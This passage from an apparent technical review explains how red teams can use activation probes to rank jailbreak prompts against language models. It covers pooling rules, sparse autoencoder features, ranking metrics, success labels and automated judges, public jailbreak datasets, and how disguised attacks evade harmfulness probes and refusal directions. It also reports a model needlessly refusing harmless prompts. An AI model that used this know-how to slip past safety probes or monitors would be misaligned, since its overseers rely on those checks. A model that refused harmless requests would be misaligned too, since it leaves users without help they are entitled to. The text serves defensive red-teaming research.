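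- Attention pooling learns during training how much weight each token should get, and averages accordingly.

Scoring every token also shows where in the prompt the score comes from. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) colours each token by its score in a heatmap.

For ordinary short prompts, the last token usually works best. It gave better results than max pooling in all six of Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons, and Tillman and Mossing found that averaging over tokens made their probes substantially worse. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports mixed results for probes that detect environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token was best for the environmental task, but max pooling was best for the other two.

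Mean pooling can fail badly on very long prompts. Suppose a 100,000-token prompt contains a 20-token harmful request, and each token scores 5 inside the request and −1 elsewhere. The mean is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request, while the maximum is 5. Kramár and colleagues saw this failure in probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks buried in long stretches of code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks, while one that combined attention with rolling windows missed 3%.

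Taking the maximum score across tokens can inflate the scores of longer prompts, because they have more tokens that might score high by accident. One of Kramár and colleagues' max-based probes wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The same effect could move long prompts up a red team's list whether or not they work, so a tester who uses the maximum should check whether the scores simply track prompt length.

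Instead of pooling, a tester can add a question after the prompt and read the activation at the end of the question, so that the model has to gather relevant information from the earlier tokens. The question adds little computation because the model can reuse its work on the prompt. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that asking the model to classify the input improved detection of malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets by up to about four AUROC points (0.04), even when the class names were meaningless. Off-topic additions helped little. Tillman and Mossing found that such questions helped most when labelled examples were scarce, as they are in a red team's first round. But both studies classified content, and the benefit may not carry over to predicting which malicious prompts will work.

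### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe gives each number a fixed weight, so it cannot represent a pattern in which one number's effect depends on another. If attacks worked only when exactly one of two numbers was high, no pair of weights would fit. A small neural network can learn such a pattern by passing the activation through a layer of intermediate units before computing the score.

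Kirch and colleagues trained a small transformer (the architecture that language models use) and a network with eight intermediate units alongside their linear probe, and found only modest differences in accuracy. Fomin's larger network, with 512 units, did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar datasets from Llama, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.912. It had about two million weights to fit, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe, so it could more easily learn peculiarities of its training data.

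Kramár and colleagues got large gains from more complex probes. In typical training runs, their best design reduced a weighted error rate from 6.4% to 2.5%. Much of that gain came from long prompts, where the pooling rule matters most. They also had far more data than a typical red team. Because results varied between runs, they trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. Logistic regression needs only one run because it has a single best solution for a given penalty. A tester with a few hundred labels should probably start with a linear probe and switch only if a more complex one ranks new prompts better.

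### Sparse autoencoder features

The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean anything a person could name, because each one takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the notation of Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*,

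$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. It also penalizes the total size of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in activation space.

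This training needs no labels, but it takes a lot of text. Tillman and Mossing trained their autoencoder on 136 billion tokens, plus 7.7 billion from chats. The autoencoder has about half a million features, of which 64 are active at a typical token. Few testers could afford to do the same for a large model. Fomin used ready-made autoencoders, which were publicly available for only two of the models in the study.

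In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes from features. They computed each feature's average strength in the positive and the negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to those. Some small experiments suggest that features contain information about jailbreak success. *Apart Research* (2024) describes a two-day hackathon project in which a classifier on features separated successful attacks from failed ones, though the team said the result needed further validation. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports on the 100 features most correlated with jailbreak success in Llama 3.1 8B. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of them on average, and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Choosing features for their correlation with success guarantees some gap, so the comparison would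 be more informative on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

Features mostly don't work better than raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification tasks. They asked whether adding feature-based probes would help a practitioner who tries several ordinary probes and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The practitioner would have picked a feature-based probe for 14 of the tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse. The researchers also tested three conditions that red teams work in. Features gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and feature-based probes did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when some labels were wrong. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, reached a similar result on 15 tasks and ten models. The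 best detectors were directions computed from raw activations for the concept in question, ahead of features from ready-made autoencoders.

Results are mixed on whether probes detect attacks better from raw activations or from autoencoder features. On Llama, Fomin's raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.838 for the feature-based probe. The raw probe used a later layer, but a raw probe on the same layer as the features was just as accurate, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. On Gemma 3 27B, the feature-based probe was right 76.2% of the time and the raw probe 68.3%. Tillman and Mossing also found that features worked better for detecting harassment and violence, as long as they took each feature's maximum over all the tokens. But Kantamneni and colleagues matched the benefits of reading many tokens with simpler methods that didn't use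 an autoencoder.

One drawback of features is that they lose information. Setting all but 64 of half a million entries to zero discards weak signals that a probe might have used, and the rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly.

A tester can use features to explain a score. Feature $j$ contributes $w_j z_j$ to the total, so the tester can list the largest contributions and read the names of those features. If most of the top 500 prompts score high because of one feature, they may all exploit the same weakness, and the tester might prefer to use some of the budget on other prompts.

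Feature names can mislead. A language model usually writes them from examples of text that activate the feature. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the eight features that best separated the examples. One was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but another's label was about materials for scientific experiments. Either the second label was wrong or the feature was picking up a coincidence in the training data. One concept may also be spread over several features, and a feature may not respond to some cases its name covers.

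Even a correctly named feature can be an unreliable reason for the probe's score. Fomin retrained the probe with each dataset left out in turn and tracked the 50 most influential features. On Llama, 28% of them lost more than half their weight or changed sign at least once, and on Gemma 44% did. These features partly reflected which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin suggests multiplying each feature's contribution by the smallest share of its weight that remained in any of these tests, so that unreliable features rank lower. The resulting explanation still describes only what the probe responded to, and the target model may have complied for some other reason.

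### Translating activations into text

Barez and colleagues discuss two newer tools that describe an activation in sentences instead of scoring it. Patchscopes uses the language model to explain its own intermediate activations, and LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about them. A tester might use either tool to ask why a prompt scored high, without training an autoencoder or relying on its labels.

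The tool is less suited to producing the ranking. It has to write text for every prompt, which uses some of the computation that ranking is meant to save, and someone still has to turn the text into a number. The text can also be fluent but wrong. A wrong description wastes at most one test, but the tester should treat every description as a guess and check it against the model's response.

### Measuring a ranking

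Suppose two probes, X and Y, each rank the same ten prompts, three of which would work. To keep the example simple, both probes give the same scores from top to bottom, but they put different prompts in each place:

| Rank | Score | Probe X's prompt | Probe Y's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | works | fails |
| 2 | 0.85 | works | fails |
| 3 | 0.75 | fails | works |
| 4 | 0.65 | fails | works |
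| 5 | 0.55 | fails | works |
| 6 | 0.45 | fails | fails |
| 7 | 0.35 | fails | fails |
| 8 | 0.25 | fails | fails |
| 9 | 0.15 | works | fails |
| 10 | 0.05 | fails | fails |

The list contains 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a working prompt and a failing one. Each probe ranks the working prompt higher in 15 of them, so both probes have an AUROC of 0.71.

Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ prompts that work. Recall at $k$ is the share of all working prompts that appear in the top $k$. If a tester can run only two tests, probe X has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%, while probe Y has zero for both. With five tests, Y is better, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, against 40% and 67% for X. The better probe depends on the number of tests, which is not a factor in AUROC.

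The mismatch can be much larger in a realistic pool, such as the one with 50,000 prompts, 1,000 successes and a budget of 500 tests. If a probe gives its highest scores to 600 near-identical prompts that all fail, and then ranks everything else perfectly, its AUROC is 0.988, but the tester finds no successes. If another probe ranks 500 successes first and orders the rest at random, its AUROC is only 0.75, but every test finds a success. Its recall at 500 is then 50%, the highest possible, because the budget covers only half of the successes.

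Real probes can also have nearly the same AUROC but perform differently among the highest scores. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four pooling rules for probes that read the prompt and response together to detect harmful responses. The last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.972 and the rolling-mean probe 0.971. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe responses, the last-token probe caught 74% of the harmful ones and the rolling-mean probe caught 93%. Some of that gap arose because the thresholds did not hold on new data, where the last-token probe flagged 2.5% of safe responses and the rolling-mean probe flagged 6.8%.

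Calibration is a separate property. A probe is calibrated if about 30% of the prompts it scores near 0.3 work, and likewise for other scores. The ten scores in the table add up to 5, so either probe predicts five successes, but there are only three. Halving every score would lower the prediction to 2.5 and leave the order, the AUROC and the precision unchanged. In practice, ten prompts are far too few to judge calibration.

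Probes for rare failures are often badly calibrated because of how they are trained. Kirch and colleagues balanced their data so that half the attacks were successes. A probe trained this way starts from a 50% chance of success, so it will overestimate the chance for nearly every prompt in a pool where 2% work. The tester can correct for this by adding $\log(0.02/0.98)$, about −3.89, to the probe's bias. If prompts A, B and C came from such a pool and the probe was trained on balanced data, their scores would fall from 0.82, 0.33 and 0.63 to about 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03.

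The tester would still run A first, but would now expect it to fail about eleven times in twelve. The sum of the corrected scores for the 500 chosen prompts is the number expected to work. If far fewer work, the probe's scores are probably inaccurate for this pool, and the tester should retrain it before testing more prompts.

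## What should the probe be trained to predict, and on which data?

The probe should be trained to predict whether an attack works, but public datasets rarely record this. Most published safety probes predict something else, usually whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it. Those labels are easier to produce because a request's harmfulness doesn't depend on which model receives it, and a program can spot most refusals by looking for stock phrases. But ranking prompts with a probe trained on either label can waste most of the testing budget.

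### Three labels and four prompts

Consider a plain harmful request that the model refuses, a jailbreak that works, a jailbreak that the model refuses, and a harmless question:

| Prompt | Is the request harmful? | Does the model refuse? | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | yes | yes | no |
| Working jailbreak | yes | no | yes |
| Failed jailbreak | yes | yes | no |
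| Harmless question | no | no | no |

A perfect harmfulness probe would give the first three prompts the same score, so the tester would be as likely to run the plain request as the working jailbreak. With a refusal probe, the tester has to start with the prompts that the model is least likely to refuse. A perfect refusal probe would give the working jailbreak the same score as the harmless question. Few prompts in a red team's pool start out harmless, but a program that rewrites harmful requests will probably soften some of them until nothing harmful is left, and those would be among the first that the tester runs. A perfect probe would rank the working jailbreak above all the other prompts only if it were trained on the success label.

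A probe trained to predict harmfulness can rank prompts in the wrong order, because the disguise that gets a request past the model can also lower its harmfulness score. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on the middle layer of Vicuna 7B separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933. When an attacker adapted the harmful requests to evade the probe, their scores fell by 66 points on average, so a tester using those scores would run the plain requests first and the disguised ones last. The drop would probably be smaller for prompts that weren't written to evade a probe. But *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that seven kinds of jailbreak shifted the activations of five models towards those of safe prompts. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks had lower harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction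 in most of the models it covers.

On Llama 2, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, a similar probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. Blocking them barely changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all of them would have failed anyway. A tester who started with the prompts that scored highest for harmfulness would have used up the available tests on these failing prompts.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

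The tester could combine the two easier labels by looking for prompts that score high for harmfulness and low for refusal. Two perfect probes would then pick out the working jailbreak in the table. This can work on real attacks only if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately and both scores stay accurate on jailbreaks.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models. For each model, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's activations largely stopped it from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga. They called it the refusal direction, although they computed it from instructions labeled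 harmful or harmless. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so labeling such data by harmfulness or by refusal gives almost the same result.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the accepted harmful instructions had activations close to those of other harmful instructions. At the last formatting token, just before the reply, their activations were closer to those of instructions that the model accepts. The refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern. So activations at the end of the instruction mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply mostly reflected whether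 the model was about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether these directions causally affect the model's answers. They followed a harmless instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of their online post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. In reply, Zhao and colleagues conceded that the refusal direction may be shallow and mainly make the model produce refusal wording. This limitation matters less for ranking prompts, which only requires predicting the outcome, than for explaining refusal.

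The model refuses harmless requests often enough to matter. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Llama 2 refused 88% of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a dataset designed to provoke needless refusals.

Different kinds of jailbreak affect the harmfulness and refusal signals differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak. Prompts that gave the model a persona scored high for harmfulness and low for refusal, as the combined rule requires. Prompts that a second model had rewritten scored low for harmfulness and high for refusal. Requests disguised as code scored low on both, much like harmless prompts. The combined rule would therefore find only the first kind. In a middle layer, the two directions were nearly the same, so a tester could hardly tell the signals apart there.

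A probe trained on success labels can learn from the outcomes how much weight to give each signal, so it doesn't need a fixed rule for combining them. A linear probe would still perform poorly if different attack families needed opposite weights. Because the two token positions contain different information, a tester could also give the probe the activations from both.

### Judges, models and repeated tries

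The success labels used to train the probe come from a judge, and the judge's mistakes do the most damage when successes are rare. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 random prompts and 2% of them, or 200, work. If the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but marks 5% of the failures as successes, it will produce 180 correct success labels and 490 false ones, so 73% of the prompts labelled as successes will be failures. The tester can correct many of these errors by having people, or a more careful judge, recheck only the 670 prompts marked as successes.

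Random labeling errors would mostly weaken the probe. Errors that vary with the type of attack are worse, because they teach the probe to prefer the wrong attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and judged the results in three ways. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When they read the 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English. A probe trained on the refusal-phrase program's labels would direct a tester to those prompts first. The classifier made a different kind of error, or at least applied a different standard,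 when it found no successes for an attack based on nested fiction that the language model judged successful in 37.3% of cases.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared nine automated judges with human scores on 1,361 responses. The judge that searched for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the attack methods in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. One reason is that attacks that get past refusals often make the model's answers worse. The best judges were a classifier from the HarmBench project and StrongREJECT's own scorers, with average errors close to zero and correlations between 0.82 and 0.90. A tester should therefore use a judge that checks whether the response helps the attacker, especially when labeling data to train a probe.

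The labels are also specific to the model that was attacked. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that the same automated attack succeeded on about 74 of 100 harmful requests with Vicuna and about 15 with Llama 2. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasive rewrites worked on all 50 requests with Vicuna and on 11 with Llama 2. Updating a model will usually change fewer outcomes than switching to a different one, but the update may target the attacks in the probe's training data. After an update, the tester can rerun a random sample of old prompts and see how many outcomes have changed before deciding whether to keep the remaining labels.

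Even on one model, whether a prompt succeeds depends on how many times the tester tries it. Nguyen and colleagues found no successes when they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 once each. When they sampled 100 responses per request, their language-model judge found at least one unsafe response for half of the requests. Some of those may be errors, since the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a safe response for an unsafe one. The label should therefore record both the number of unsafe responses and the number of tries. Logistic regression can use the fraction of unsafe responses directly, so a prompt that produced three unsafe responses in ten tries gets a label of 0.3.

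### What the public datasets contain

Researchers who train or test safety probes mostly use the same few datasets:

| Dataset | Size and origin | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 instructions written by a language model | All are meant to be harmful |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 behaviours, including copyright violations and requests that involve images | All are meant to be harmful |
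| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics | Harmful or harmless request |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 questions, 70% of them new | All are meant to be harmful |
| BeaverTails (2023) | More than 330,000 pairs of questions and answers, labelled by people | Harmful or harmless answer |
| WildJailbreak (2024) | About 262,000 machine-written prompts, both plain and disguised | Harmful or harmless request |
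| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 instructions written by a language model | None, but researchers treat them as harmless |
| Dolly (2023) | 15,000 instructions written by employees of the company Databricks | None, but researchers treat them as harmless |
| UltraChat (2023) | Machine-written conversations, 200,000 in the commonly used version | None, but researchers treat them as harmless |
| XSTest (2023) | 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 200 harmful ones for contrast | Harmful or harmless request |

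None of these labels records whether an attack works on a particular target model. A tester can start from the harmful requests, but then has to turn them into attacks, run them and judge the responses.

AdvBench is the most dated of the harmful sets. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that some requests are impossible for a text model, including one for a music video. *Behind the Mask* (2025) notes that AdvBench and *JailbreakBench* (2024) mostly ask for harm openly, and presents a set that hides it inside technical design tasks. Plain requests also give a probe few successes to learn from. Arditi and colleagues report that, with no jailbreak, Llama 2 models complied with at most 0.5% of the 159 standard requests in HarmBench's test set, and Qwen models with 7%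 to 9.5%.

The datasets also overlap. *JailbreakBench* took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and about a tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench. A researcher who trains on one dataset and tests on another may be testing partly on requests from the training data. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) points out that static collections also become outdated as attackers invent new techniques.

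*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained separate probes for refusal and harmfulness on a mixture of WildJailbreak, OR-Bench, AdvBench, UltraChat and other data. The harmfulness probe was 91% accurate on test examples from the same mixture, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar examples. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares each attack with a baseline in which the model receives the same request without the attack. This comparison is also useful for labelling, because it distinguishes attacks that overcame a refusal from requests the model would have answered anyway.

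### How harmfulness probes fail

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give the most direct evidence that probes can learn the wrong thing from such data. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones in seven models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's activations at the last token and was trained on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%.

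They then trained the probes on Alpaca plus one of two malicious datasets and tested them on other datasets. The probes classified between 0% and 30.5% of the HarmBench prompts as malicious, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of the AdvBench prompts. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the Dolly prompts as benign. So the probes classified most prompts from unfamiliar datasets as benign, whether or not the prompts were malicious.

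Three further tests suggest what the probes had learned. In the first, a word-count classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on the original datasets and never below 84%. It had no access to the model, so the near-perfect scores didn't require information found only in the activations.

In another test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each malicious prompt but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the rewrites, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so they had evidently learned how malicious prompts in these datasets tend to be phrased. They had also learned trigger words, because they misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts,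 such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Changing the probe's design made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network were also 99% accurate on familiar data and fell to 23–30% on the harmless rewrites. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94–98% accurate on familiar data. Probes on base models, which have had no refusal training, did about as well as probes on chat models, so the probes can't have depended on anything the model learned from that training.

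Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The probe had not learned to detect a distinction that the models could make.

The low accuracy on unfamiliar prompts doesn't necessarily mean the probe ranks them badly, because accuracy here counts how many prompts scored above a fixed threshold. A probe that gives low scores to everything unfamiliar will have low accuracy even if it ranks nearly every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The false alarms on harmless rewrites and on XSTest are more worrying for ranking, because they show that the score depends heavily on wording.

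A probe can also learn to recognise a dataset by its topics or style. The early-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUROC of 0.866. The middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, but it still scored 0.792 on the two harmless collections. A red team's pool often combines several sources, and a probe like this could rank prompts from one source above those from another regardless of whether they work.

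### Narrow training data or missing information

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing, but they trained each probe on only two datasets. If every malicious example comes from one source and every benign example from another, the probe can separate them by any consistent difference in phrasing, length or topic, and training does nothing to discourage this. Fomin trained probes on many datasets, and they performed much better on unfamiliar ones.

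Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested how much the training data matters for probes that detect hidden instructions to AI agents. In the usual training data, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read a hidden instruction, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two kinds therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has read. A baseline given only seven such numbers reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, almost as high as the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

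Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin" (the same point in a conversation without the hidden instruction) and with a harmless notice in the same formatting. At the default threshold, standard probes in a typical model flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless notices. After they added examples of both kinds to the training data, together with attacks in plain text, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. The AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their clean twins rose from 0.87 to 0.98. Part of the improvement came from changing the classifier, but the new classifier trained on the old data still flagged 59% of the twins and 95% of the notices.

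Matching the harmless examples closely mattered more than adding more of them. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins alone cut the false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation cut it only to 45%.

The improvement carried over only partly to new material. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats for which the training data had no harmless examples, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them. In applications it had not seen in training, it caught 58% of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold, while the standard probe caught 95%. Its scores there were lower for attacks and their clean twins alike, but it ranked the attacks above the twins more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

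A word-frequency classifier trained on the improved data also separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe, so this test doesn't show that activations contain anything extra. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*. They trained probes to recognise instructions to a robot that sound innocent but are physically dangerous, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. On an existing benchmark, a word-frequency classifier was already 79.8% accurate, compared with 86% to 88% for their probes. They then built a set in which each object and each place appeared about equally often in safe and unsafe instructions, so that only the combination mattered. The word-frequency classifier fell to chance, with an AUROC of 0.497. The probe reached 0.718 on combinations not seen in training, but only 0.398 on a control task with the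 same structure and labels unrelated to physics. The activations did contain information about danger that the individual words lacked, but the probe scored far below the near-perfect results common on easier datasets.

Narrow data therefore explains much of the failure that Wang and colleagues found, though probably not all of it. Both later studies also predicted what was in the prompt, and neither trained a probe to predict whether an attack would work.

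### Building a training set for success

The same precautions apply to success labels, but the shortcuts differ. If most of the successes in the training data use one role-play template, the probe can score well by recognising the template. It can also score well by recognising a few requests that are easy to get answered however the attacker words them. The second shortcut could be strong. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacks on Vicuna tended to get past different safeguards on the same requests, and the difficulty of each request explained 71% of that association.

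Matched pairs make both shortcuts less useful. For each attack that works, the tester looks for a failed attack that makes the same request with the same technique and differs only in wording. A program that generates many variants of each attack will often produce such pairs anyway. Trying each technique on many requests, and vice versa, also helps, so that neither is enough to predict the outcome by itself.

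Rewriting all the training prompts in one style could remove differences between sources. Wang and colleagues used rewriting to expose a shortcut but did not train probes on the rewritten prompts, so it is uncertain how well this would work. If the labels record whether each jailbreak succeeded, the tester would also have to run every rewritten prompt again and judge the new response, because rewording a jailbreak can stop it from working.

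The split between training and test data matters as much as the data's content. A random split can easily put near-copies of the same prompt on both sides. AdvBench, for example, contains 24 bomb-making requests. It is safer to group similar prompts into clusters and keep each cluster on one side. The tester should also keep all prompts that make the same request on one side, so that the probe is never trained on a test request, even in a different disguise. The robot study did something similar by holding out whole combinations of objects and places.

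Holding out a whole attack family is the hardest test because it imitates the arrival of a new technique. Kirch and colleagues ran this test on probes trained with success labels, and the probes did worse on the families they had not seen. Holding out clusters and requests measures how well the probe will rank more attacks of a known kind, which may be most of the pool. Holding out families gives an estimate of how well it will rank the rest.

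The tester should also train a word-count classifier on the same labels and split as the probe. A second baseline scores each prompt only by the past success rate of its attack family. If either baseline finds as many failures as the probe within the testing budget, the tester can use it instead and doesn't need white-box access to the model.

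## How well do activation scores predict which prompts will succeed?

When a probe has been trained on the same kinds of attack that testers use, it correctly predicts whether an attack will succeed about 70% to 80% of the time, or somewhat more. On a new kind of attack, it often does little better than guessing, and sometimes does worse. Both results come from Kirch and colleagues, who, unusually, trained probes to predict whether each attack would work. Larger studies have tested probes that detect harmful traffic, but a probe can do that well and still rank attacks poorly.

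### Thirty-five attacks on five models

Kirch and colleagues rewrote each of 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods, such as role-play, encodings and prescribed answer formats. Including the unmodified requests, this gave them 10,800 prompts. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models and used the HarmBench classifier to determine which ones succeeded. For each model, they trained probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, and kept a random 20% of the prompts for testing.

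| Model | Success rate of the median method | Success rate of the best method | Probe accuracy on familiar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | over 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | over 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | at least 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | at least 70% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | over 80% |

The random split put the same methods and requests in both the training and the test data, so a probe could do well just by recognising the method. If ten of the 35 methods worked 25% of the time and the other 25 worked 4% of the time, the ten better methods would produce 71% of the successes and only 24% of the failures. A rule that predicted success only for prompts using those ten would be right 74% of the time on a balanced test, although it could not distinguish between two prompts that used the same method. Kirch and colleagues compared their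 probes with random guessing, so some of the 80% may come from recognising the method.

Whether a prompt counts as successful also depends on the judge's standard. In the study, success rates from HarmBench's judge correlated at 0.82 with those from StrongREJECT's. But *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of 40 responses HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful, produced by other attacks, in which only 3 met a stricter standard of harm that someone could act on. Many of the "successes" a probe learns from may therefore be compliant answers of little use to an attacker.

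To test the probes on unfamiliar attacks, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods and trained ten sets of probes, leaving out a different method each time. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70% and often worse than random guessing, and few probes exceeded 80%. Small neural networks also generalized poorly, as linear probes did. Accuracy was consistently higher only for Ministral, which had no explicit safety training.

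Low accuracy on a new method may only mean that the old threshold is wrong for it. But a wrong threshold can't explain accuracy below 50% on a balanced test, where the probe must have predicted success for a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Some of the lowest figures may be partly noise, since on Llama 3.2 even the best method produced only about 42 successes from 300 requests.

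When Kirch and colleagues shifted a model's activations in the direction that a nonlinear probe associated with successful attacks, the model complied more often. Shifting them in the opposite direction made it comply less often. This shows that these activations can affect compliance, but it doesn't show that the attacks themselves work by changing them in this way.

### What 80% accuracy is worth

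If 4% of a pool of 10,000 prompts would succeed, the pool contains 400 successes and 9,600 failures. A probe that correctly classifies 80% of each group would flag 320 of the successes and 1,920 of the failures. Only 320 of the 2,240 flagged prompts, or 14%, would succeed, but that is 3.6 times the base rate, so the probe still helps a lot.

In general, if the probe has accuracy $a$ on each class and the base rate is $\pi$, the success rate among flagged prompts is

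$$\frac{a\pi}{a\pi + (1-a)(1-\pi)}$$

| Base rate | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test) | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 26% | 45% | 58% | 76% |
| 4% | 9% | 14% | 27% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

A balanced test hides the problem because it contains only one failure for every success. In that test, the probe wrongly flags one failure for every four successes it finds. At a base rate of 4%, there are 24 failures for every success, so the same error rate produces six false alarms for each success it finds. Accuracy on the whole pool would mislead in a different way, because a rule that predicted failure for every prompt would be right 96% of the time and find no successes.

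However rare successes are, prompts flagged by a probe with accuracy $a$ can succeed at most $a/(1-a)$ times as often as prompts chosen at random. The limit is 4 times for an 80% accurate probe and 2.3 times for a 70% accurate one.

These figures describe all the prompts the probe flags, usually far more than a tester can run. In a pool of 50,000 prompts, the 80% accurate probe would flag 11,200. A tester who can run only 500 needs to know the success rate among the 500 highest-scoring prompts, which accuracy doesn't determine. If the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, about 320 of those 500 prompts (64%) would succeed. If 500 or more failures scored higher than every success, none of them would succeed.

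Real scores can be far from bell-shaped. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors that use model internals on twelve attack families. For some families, one detector caught far fewer attacks than bell curves with the same AUROC would predict. On Llama 2, its AUROC for one family was 0.942, but it caught 11% of those attacks when the threshold flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts and 100% when the threshold flagged 7.6%. The attacks had such similar scores that nearly all of them crossed the threshold together. This detector was separating attacks from harmless prompts, but attacks made from one template could also bunch together in a ranking by success. A tester whose budget ran out just above the bunch would miss them all.

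### Newer tests of success prediction

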